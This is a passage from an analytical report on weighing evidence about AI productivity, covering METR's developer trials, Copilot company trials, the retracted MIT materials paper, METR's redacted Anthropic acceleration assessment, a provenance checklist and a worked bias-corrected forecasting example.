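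Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, so at worst it should have made no difference to their speed. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led developers to use AI too much. Developers may also have traded speed for ease, since some found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The participant with the million-line project found that AI made repetitive work more engaging, though he did not think it made the work faster.

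The 39-point error comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and nobody has shown that it stays the same size as the tools improve, so subtracting it from every survey answer about AI would be a mistake. But the result shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI saves them time, even after many hours of using it.

### Objections to the 2025 trial

Critics often object that the developers had not learned to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots. METR replies that it trained everyone, that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI changed the result little.

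METR has much less evidence about developers with long experience of Cursor. One developer who had used it for more than 50 hours was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks moves the estimated speedup for experienced users from 25% to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether months of practice would have helped. The participant quoted above, who was new to coding agents, doubted that practice mattered much. He blamed the agents' failure to follow his project's conventions even when neighbouring files contained dozens of examples.

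Others object that the developers knew their code too well, and METR largely agrees. The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers rated as familiar and on those they could do from memory. On unfamiliar work, the same developers found AI useful, and one estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature he had never used before. This evidence is moderate because METR collected these ratings only in the second half of the trial. The objection limits who the result applies to but does not cast doubt on the result itself. A company whose staff often work on unfamiliar code should not expect a 19% slowdown.

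The sample size is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to generalize. Most of METR's methods for calculating the interval give similar results, though one that allows for differences between developers and between tasks gives a somewhat wider interval. None accounts for the possibility that the true effect would differ in a trial with other projects and tools. The LessWrong post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimated this uncertainty by assuming that effects vary as much between AI trials as they do between trials in medicine and economics. Under this assumption, a repeat trial could find that AI reduces the time taken by as much as 55% or increases it by as much as 193%. The estimated probability that AI slows people down on average was between 66% and 79%.

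These numbers are rough because the assumption comes from other fields, but they are still a reasonable warning. METR's trial is good evidence that early-2025 AI slowed these developers down on these tasks, but weak evidence about developers in general. Becker and colleagues say much the same in their paper and list the broader conclusions that readers should not draw.

### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on it the following February. Ten developers returned from the original trial and 47 were new. They completed over 800 tasks in 143 projects, including some that were smaller and younger than those in the original trial.

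For returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Some people posted that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, and *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrected them. The 18% estimate comes from ten people, and its interval includes zero.

The change since the first trial has somewhat better support. Tasks with AI took 1.19 times as long as tasks without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the later one, a 31% fall in that ratio. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for this fall is roughly 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, six of the original developers did not return, and the tasks also differed.

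METR called the new data unreliable, mainly because developers kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the trial. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

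METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more likely to refuse. Refusals are an imperfect measure of how much AI helps, because they depend on the pay and on what developers believe about AI, and the first trial had shown that those beliefs were a poor guide to its actual effect.

The coin toss still produces a fair comparison on the tasks that remain, but those may be the tasks where AI helps least. If w is the share of work that developers withhold, measured by how long it would take without AI, then:

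true saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted work + w × saving on withheld work

Suppose developers withhold a third of their work from a trial, and AI would cut the time that work takes by 60%. If the trial measures a 4% saving on the rest, the true saving across all the work is ⅔ × 4% + ⅓ × 60%, or about 23%. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values, always with a measured saving of 4%.

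| Share of work withheld | AI saves 20% on withheld work | AI saves 40% | AI saves 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| One third | 9% | 16% | 23% |
| One half | 12% | 22% | 32% |

The trial cannot show which cell is right, because nobody timed the tasks that developers withheld. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) looked for indirect evidence in the tasks they did submit. Overall, AI saved 6% of developers' time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

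TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, since the withheld tasks could have gained far more than anything in the sample.

METR's data had other problems. Some developers did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Some ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how long either had taken. Waiting an hour for an agent wastes the developer's time if she sits idle, but wastes almost none of it if she does something else. Others said that AI changed the quality of their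 finished work or which tasks they chose.

METR believes that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was likely speeding these developers up by early 2026, but its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The blog post that corrected the 18% claim overstated the problem by describing developers as unwilling to work without AI at all. METR reports that refusal affected a minority of developers and tasks, although those developers were probably the heaviest AI users.

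### Three company trials of Copilot

A company can avoid some of this refusal by deciding which employees get a new tool first. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three such trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in total. Each company gave a random group early access to GitHub Copilot. That version of Copilot was not yet an agent, so the results are indirect evidence about agents.

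Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Even with thousands of participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

Weak uptake is one reason for such a wide interval. Many developers who got access never used it, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Suppose 40% of the group with access use the tool, and the group as a whole completes 10% more tasks. If unused access has no effect, the gain among users is 10% divided by 0.4, or 25%. But dividing by 0.4 also enlarges the error, so an uncertainty of 4 points becomes 10. The 25% estimate applies to people who used the tool when they got access, and is weak evidence of how it would affect those who ignored it.

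The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that less experienced developers were more likely to take up Copilot and gained more from it. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least on familiar work, and it may help explain why the company trials found a gain and METR's first trial found a loss. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the intervals, converted to rates, are 1.06 to 1.46 for the companies and 0.72 to 0.98 for METR. The trials also used different tools and measured different outcomes. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, while METR timed tasks. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) also describes the evidence on programming as mixed, with large differences between developers, tasks and settings.

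Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies had designed and run the trials, while he and his colleagues analysed the data. Two of his coauthors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Random assignment makes it harder for a seller to get a favourable result by choosing whom to compare, but the seller still chooses which outcome to measure and when to stop the trial. The comparison group in these trials later got Copilot too, which limits the evidence on long-term effects.

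Removing people after randomization can also weaken the comparison. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues began with 1,746 people and kept 1,521. Nearly all of those removed were not software developers, which Copilot could hardly have changed. Sixteen had moved to another part of the company. Copilot might conceivably have influenced those moves, but they involved only 1% of the developers.

### An agent that does the whole task

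In a trial of coding tools, researchers measure the output of the same workers who might refuse to give up AI. A trial avoids this problem if the agent does the whole task and customers or applicants are randomly assigned to it. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) describes such a trial at a recruitment firm. About 70,000 job applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

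Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. The last two figures compare shares of all applicants. Since 1.17/1.18 is about 0.99, people who started the job after an AI interview were about as likely to stay 30 days as those who started after a human one. The agent therefore does not seem to have raised hiring by letting through people who soon left.

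These outcomes don't depend on anyone's memory of how long the work took, and the sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. But interviews for one firm's vacancies are short, similar and numerous, which makes them unusually easy to randomize. The result is strong evidence that an agent can conduct these interviews, but it provides very little evidence about work where every task is different. It also covers only one step in hiring, since people still made the decisions.

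### Comparing two models on one task

Researchers can also avoid refusals from programmers by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot published on 30 November. All participants had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an AI model). METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

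Participants never had to work without AI, and they could not hold back the tasks where it helps most. Because the task was fixed, they also could not substitute a different one.

In exchange, METR gave up the comparison with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 made them only 1.8 times as fast. The pilot cannot distinguish between these cases. It also cannot show how much of people's real work resembles speeding up a script, a task with a clear goal and a result that a computer can measure.

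The 1.8 is also a ratio of times, which can look large even when the results are close, because progress on this kind of task often slows after the easy improvements. For example, people with Opus 4.6 might cut the script's running time by 50% in eight hours, while people with Fable 5 might reach 50% after 4.4 hours and 55% after eight. The Fable 5 group would be 1.8 times as fast to the same point, but their final script would be only slightly better.

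Hua points out that studies with assigned tasks do not show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Hua's study of the Fable 5 suspension found no clear change in the share of pull requests that developers merged. This result and METR's can both be right, because METR's task was hard enough for a stronger model to help, while Hua's developers may mostly have given their agents easier work. Hua also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one in METR's pilot.

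Trials that give every participant some form of AI can also compare an agent with a weaker tool. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. In one condition, students used an agent that edited the code directly, while in the other they used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers chose the chatbot over a no-AI group because people in no-AI groups often use ChatGPT anyway.

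Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than students without it. They then scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked, and were not much better at extending it without the agent. A trial that ended after the first task would have recorded only the gain. The students worked on a toy project with an older model, GPT-4.1, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

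Balepur and colleagues also report that the agent group did worse at extending their code than chatbot users whose first version was equally good. This finding is weaker than the others because the agent affected how good the first version was, so random assignment doesn't make these subgroups comparable as it did the original groups. A student who did well with only a chatbot was probably a strong programmer, while a student who did equally well with an agent may not have been.

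### How practitioners run trials

Many of these difficulties are common to the whole field. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. Kelly and colleagues summarize the problems these practitioners reported. Models change quickly, and so does what people can do without the newest one. Participants differ widely in how well they use AI, and researchers cannot keep people in a real workplace from using other tools.

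Trials from different years are hard to compare because the comparison group's baseline changes. In 2023 a comparison group might have worked with a search engine. By 2026 many people had used AI every day for years, and some may have lost practice at working without it. If so, a later trial would show a larger gain from an equally good agent because the comparison group had become slower.

Paskov and colleagues also collected remedies. Shared libraries of standard tasks would let several teams run the same trial, which would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. Better records and control of model versions would let readers know exactly what each trial tested. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the version for the length of a trial and checking whether participants follow their instructions. But if the version is fixed, a year-long trial may end with a precise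 estimate for a model that few people still use.

Kelly and colleagues also propose a stricter statistical threshold for new claims. Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, and the proposal would lower that to 0.5%. Based on a rough calculation from the published intervals and errors, this probability is about 3% for METR's 2025 slowdown and about 1% for the gain in the three company trials, so neither would pass. With the same estimate, METR would have needed about 400 tasks instead of 246 to meet the stricter threshold.

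## Who can check the evidence

A stricter statistical threshold protects readers from chance results but not from unsound data. Readers usually have only the researchers' word for where the data came from. Provenance covers who produced the evidence, what they stood to gain and whether outsiders can check it. GRADE reviewers address part of this when they look for publication bias, but they mostly assume that a study was carried out as reported. Poor provenance limits how much even the best study design can prove, so provenance needs its own scale.

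### A trial that outsiders could not trace

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave its more than 1,000 researchers, in random order, an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder's summary, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations. The paper also reported that the researchers became less satisfied with their work.

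The provisional ranking puts randomized field trials that measure real output at the top, and the paper impressed economists. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize, praised it, and David Autor told the Wall Street Journal that he was "floored", according to *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited it. They were all repeating one paper, though a reader who saw the finding in all these places might have thought it was well established.

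An outside computer scientist raised the doubts, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. Acemoglu and Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, took their own concerns to MIT, which held a confidential review early in 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the site hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn because the author, who had by then left the university, had not requested this himself.

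MIT cited student privacy law and did not say what was wrong with the data, so readers have to take its verdict on trust too. The verdict is still credible because, like a supplier's admission of fault, it embarrassed the institution that issued it, along with two of its best-known economists. It removes one piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but doesn't show that AI fails to help them.

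Readers could see from the start that the paper did not name the company, so outsiders could not ask it whether the trial had happened. This was a reason to give the paper less weight than its design suggested. Companies often insist on anonymity, and many honest studies leave them unnamed, so the omission did not suggest misconduct.

A rough calculation shows how much less. Let g be the probability that a study's data are genuine. Suppose that a genuine trial reports a gain 90% of the time if AI helps and 5% of the time if it doesn't, while false data always show a gain. A reported gain is then more likely if AI helps than if it doesn't, by a factor of:

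[0.9g + (1 − g)] / [0.05g + (1 − g)]

A factor of 1 would make the report worthless as evidence. The table compares the usual 5% threshold with a stricter one of 0.5%.

| Probability that the data are genuine | Factor with a 5% threshold | Factor with a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 180 |
| 99% | 15 | 60 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The stricter threshold makes the evidence ten times as strong if the data are certainly genuine, but barely helps if there is a one-in-ten chance that they are not. With that much doubt, no design can raise the factor above 10. To get past that limit, somebody else has to examine the data.

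### What the 95% counted

Three months after MIT disowned the paper, a much more pessimistic report from a project at the MIT Media Lab made headlines. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) stated that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return". The researchers had interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders.

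The MIT report uses more than one definition of success. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage in which 5% of "integrated AI pilots" extract "millions in value", while most have "no measurable P&L impact" (profit and loss). The passage is about pilots, but the report's headline claim is about organizations. If one of a company's ten pilots earns millions and the other nine fail, the company has still succeeded. A pilot that saves $200,000 fits neither description in the passage. Elsewhere the report counts a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives noticed a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. This definition depends on the kind of estimate that workers find hard to make.

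The 5% may also be a share of all organizations, not just of those that ran a pilot. In Rossman Partners' summary, *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organizations evaluated AI systems built for business use, 20% piloted one and 5% put one into production. If all of that 5% ran a pilot first, a quarter of the organizations that piloted a system went on to use it. For general tools such as ChatGPT, more than 80% ran a pilot and about 40% deployed one, so on the same assumption roughly half of those that ran a pilot went on to deploy.

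"No measurable impact" also doesn't mean no impact. A tool that saves $500,000 a year at a company with costs of $1 billion cuts them by 0.05%, which nobody would notice in the accounts. A pilot can also be reported as having no measurable impact because nobody measured its effect. The sample is small, too. Five percent of 52 organizations is two or three, and if the count was three, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Even that interval assumes the 52 were a random sample of companies.

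Press coverage changed the claim again. Estrada (2025), one of the first journalists to cover the report, wrote in Fortune that about 5% of pilots "achieve rapid revenue acceleration". A tool that cuts costs without adding sales would fail that test. She also gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, figures that may come from a different version of the report. Within days, according to Fortune (2025), investors took the report as an indictment of AI in general and sold shares, although that was "not exactly what the research said".

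Sceptical findings can also serve their publisher's interests. NANDA develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and its report attributes failed pilots largely to tools that do not learn from their users, a fault that better agents might fix. Even so, most pilots in early 2025 may well have earned nothing. But to check the 95% figure, an outsider would need a list of the organizations, what each one answered and how the researchers classified the answers.

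### METR inside Anthropic

METR had far better access to the evidence for its study of Anthropic than readers of either MIT paper have. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines whether the company is improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration is due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and headcount. They did not try those models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

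Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main numerical evidence was Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
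|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row looks more precise than it should. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, and that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Someone could therefore have picked 2.9 from these records to make a dramatic claim or 1.1 to make a sceptical one. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering a study, which means publishing their measure and method before they see the results. Publishing the whole range, as METR did, offers some of the same protection.

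The 1.4 is also open to interpretation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first is right, some of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR could not observe what would have happened without AI, so the 80% is an informed opinion. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa notes that the staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came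 from AI.

Under GRADE, this before-and-after comparison would rank well below the trial that Toner-Rodgers described. The comparison still deserves far more weight, because nobody doubts that METR's data exist.

### What privileged access gained

Access to the scores of unreleased models changed the answer in at least two ways. The scores show progress earlier than public launches do, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. They also bear on whether progress sped up only briefly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain.

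METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it gave readers a misleading idea of how close the company was to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*,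 Associated Press).

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's baseline may be lower, because Anthropic's progress was relatively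 slow for part of the period it covers, so a doubling by METR's measure may not count as one under Anthropic's policy.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

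The hidden evidence matters less for the size of the acceleration than for its cause and whether it will continue. METR's own judgement put the size at about 1.3 to 3 times, a range nearly as wide as the 1.1 to 2.9 from its published analyses. METR reported no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about the overall result. Other experts could have helped most with this evidence. In September, before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators. METR's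 assessment does not meet that standard, although Anthropic made the redactions.

How far readers can rely on METR also depends on its independence, which Gyges (2026) disputes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's reliance on free access that Anthropic can revoke fits poorly with the second requirement.

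METR's record is evidence against the idea that it goes easy on Anthropic. When METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and it judged the evidence inadequate to support the report's conclusion. In November it criticized the public wording on acceleration. But both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Gyges's most serious objection is that an evaluator's access can be revoked, because the published report wouldn't show whether the evaluator had avoided an awkward request for fear of losing access.

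A second evaluator, with different funding and the same unredacted evidence, would reduce the need to trust METR. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should ask to see the full report. Until someone else has read it, METR's assessment is weaker evidence than a result that anyone can reproduce. It is still better evidence of faster progress than the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic announced, because METR chose its own measures and published results that weaken its headline finding.

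### A provenance checklist

These questions apply to any study, whatever its design and whether its findings favour AI or not. Good answers to four of them do not make up for data that nobody outside the team has seen.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Data access:** who outside the team can examine the raw data? | Anyone, as with a published Lean proof | Nobody, and the paper does not name the company |
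| **Funding:** who paid, in money or in kind? | People with no stake in the result | The seller, as when Microsoft's staff studied its own engineers' use of Copilot |
| **Right to publish:** who can block or edit the findings? | Only the researchers | The company, without having to tell readers |
| **Preregistration:** did the researchers fix their measure and method before seeing the results? | Yes, in a dated public plan that explains any later changes | No, and they report one figure without the alternatives |
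| **Replication:** has another team found the same thing? | Yes, with its own data and funding | No, although many people cite the original |

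## How forecasters can combine the evidence

Suppose a forecaster has to predict how much agents will raise a firm's output next year, and a company's claim, usage logs and a trial lead to different estimates. Grading the sources shows which to trust most, but the forecast still has to be one number with a range around it. The obvious shortcut is to average the published results.

### Why a simple average fails

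In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity. A typical paper used about five. Researchers measured even task time in incompatible ways. Some timed developers, while others asked them to rate their agreement with a statement or drew conclusions from interviews. The reviewers could often compare only the direction of such results, so they judged a statistical average infeasible.

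Counting how many results are positive or negative has problems too. Of the 167 results that Wittig and colleagues coded, 63% were positive, but the share was 82% among results that were only described as a tendency and 54% among those that were tested statistically. Some survey questions could not record harm. A developer who disagrees that AI improved her productivity may mean that it stayed the same or that it fell. A tally also counts a 2% gain the same as a doubling.

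*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* divided each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome to put commits, lines of code and task times on one scale. The average of 16 estimates was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. However, the average was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the true effects in the last two settings could easily be zero. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from about −0.6 to 1.3, so the overall average is of little use for predicting the effect at a particular company.

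### Correcting each source before weighting it

Medical researchers often have to combine studies that differ in quality and relevance. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, developed a method for this using eight studies of an injection given to some pregnant women. They warn against weighting studies by quality scores, partly because a score does not show whether a study's answer is too high or too low. GRADE's levels and any ranking of evidence by kind have the same limitation.

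Forecasters can start with a precise question. For agents, it might be how much value a company's programmers will produce next year, divided by what they would have produced without AI. Forecasters then convert each source's result to an estimate of that ratio, as far as possible. A study of pull requests needs a correction because pull requests are only a proxy for value. A study of engineers who already had AI editors needs another because its baseline isn't work without AI.

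Natural logarithms make the arithmetic easier. An uplift of 2 becomes 0.69 and an uplift of 0.5 becomes −0.69, so doubling and halving count equally. A source that always overstates uplift by a fifth is 0.18 too high, whatever the true value. The chance error σ is the logarithm of the top of a published 95% interval minus the logarithm of the bottom, divided by 3.92. In METR's 2025 trial, the interval for the rate of work was 0.72 to 0.98 times normal, so σ is about 0.08.

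The next step is to estimate each source's bias. Turner and colleagues asked four assessors what effect a study might appear to find even if the treatment did nothing. Each assessor marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. Forecasters can similarly ask what uplift a company might have announced if its agents had made no difference. If a forecaster's range is 0.9 to 2.5, the expected bias is the midpoint of that range on the log scale, about 0.4. The uncertainty about the bias, τ, is half the range's width on the same scale, about 0.5.

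The forecaster subtracts the expected bias and weights what remains by its precision:

corrected value = reported log uplift − expected bias

weight = 1/(σ² + τ²)

The combined estimate is the weighted average of the corrected values, and its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. Even a huge study with a σ close to zero cannot have a weight above 1/τ².

In the medical example, these corrections changed the estimated benefit only slightly but made its interval about 60% wider. The largest study lost the most precision. Its standard error almost doubled because its large sample had not reduced its bias.

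The more outsiders can check a seller's claim, the less forecasters should correct for the seller's interest. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, describes a consultant to the tobacco industry who showed that a study of passive smoking had reported an impossibly small error for its sample size. Anyone could repeat the calculation, so it did not matter who paid him. By the same reasoning, a published Lean proof needs almost no correction for its author's interest, while a saving that a company calculated from private records may need a large one.

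### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster wants to predict next year's average uplift from coding agents at a software company. Before looking at any sources, she expects an uplift of about 1.11 (0.10 in logarithms, with a spread of 0.30). This starting estimate, called the prior, covers uplifts from 0.61 to 1.99.

She then finds three estimates of the uplift. A company that sells agents claims 2.0, usage logs from a similar firm suggest 1.24, and a trial of last year's agents found 1.04. She expects the company's estimate to be much too high and the estimate from the logs to be slightly too high. She expects the trial's estimate to be too low for next year because agents have improved since. The spread in the table combines σ and τ, which are 0.06 and 0.20 for the trial.

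| Source | Reported uplift | In logarithms | Expected bias | Corrected | Spread | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 18% |
| Company claim | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 6% |
| Usage logs | 1.24 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Old trial | 1.04 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 36% |

The weighted average is 0.152, an uplift of about 1.16 (95% range 0.91 to 1.49). The simple average of the three reported uplifts is 1.43.

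Forecasters can also use the range to estimate probabilities for yes-or-no questions. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about an 89% chance that the agents raise output at all, a 29% chance that the uplift exceeds 1.25, and a 2% chance that it exceeds 1.5.

Without the company's claim, the estimate falls only to about 1.15, so the forecaster does not need to settle how far to trust the company. She would do better to spend her time on the logs and the trial.

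### When the assumed biases are wrong

The bias estimates are judgements. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, warn that if the experts making them are wrong, the corrected result will carry their mistakes. They describe medical studies that report how the answer changes under a range of assumptions. The next table does this for the invented example, with the spreads unchanged.

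| Changed assumption | Combined uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16 |
| The company's claim has no bias | 1.19 |
| The logs are too high by 0.20, not 0.05 | 1.10 |
| The logs are too low by 0.10 | 1.24 |
| The trial has no bias | 1.12 |
| The trial is too low by 0.30, not 0.10 | 1.25 |
| The logs are too high by 0.20 and the trial has no bias | 1.06 |
| The logs are too low by 0.10 and the trial by 0.30 | 1.33 |

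All these answers lie within the original range, but a company might reasonably buy agents at 1.33 and decline at 1.06. If two advisers disagree about the purchase, they can use the table to find which assumption to discuss.

Leaving out τ is a worse mistake than getting a bias somewhat wrong. If the forecaster gives the trial only its chance error of 0.06, the trial gets 87% of the weight and the range narrows to 1.03–1.29. She would then conclude that the agents almost certainly help, but only because she ignored her doubts about whether an old trial still applies.

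Where measured biases exist, they are better than guesses. Villner and Bottai cite medical reviewers who adjusted the results of observational studies because separate research had found that the median study overestimated the benefit by 30%. Very little such research exists for AI agents. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' estimates of their speed were too high by 0.40 on the log scale, but a forecaster who applies that correction to another survey should also use a large τ.

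### One source in many reports

The weighting formula assumes that each source's errors are independent. Suppose ten news stories repeat the invented company's claim, and the forecaster enters each as a separate source. The estimate rises from 1.16 to 1.23, and the range becomes 1.01 to 1.49. This range seems to rule out the possibility that the agents make no difference, even though the repeated stories add no new evidence.

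Professional reviewers double-count trials too. Senn found a review of lung disease drugs that included both a trial and a paper pooling that trial with another. A forecaster could easily do the same with AI by counting Wittig and colleagues' review alongside METR's 2025 trial and the three company trials of Copilot, because the review already includes them.

Agreement between news outlets can be equally misleading. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, and The Decoder both reported in July that the best agent completed 16.1% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both took the figure from the index's developers, so the two reports count as only one measurement. One of the developers, the Center for AI Safety, gives 15.8% on its own page, a trivial difference.

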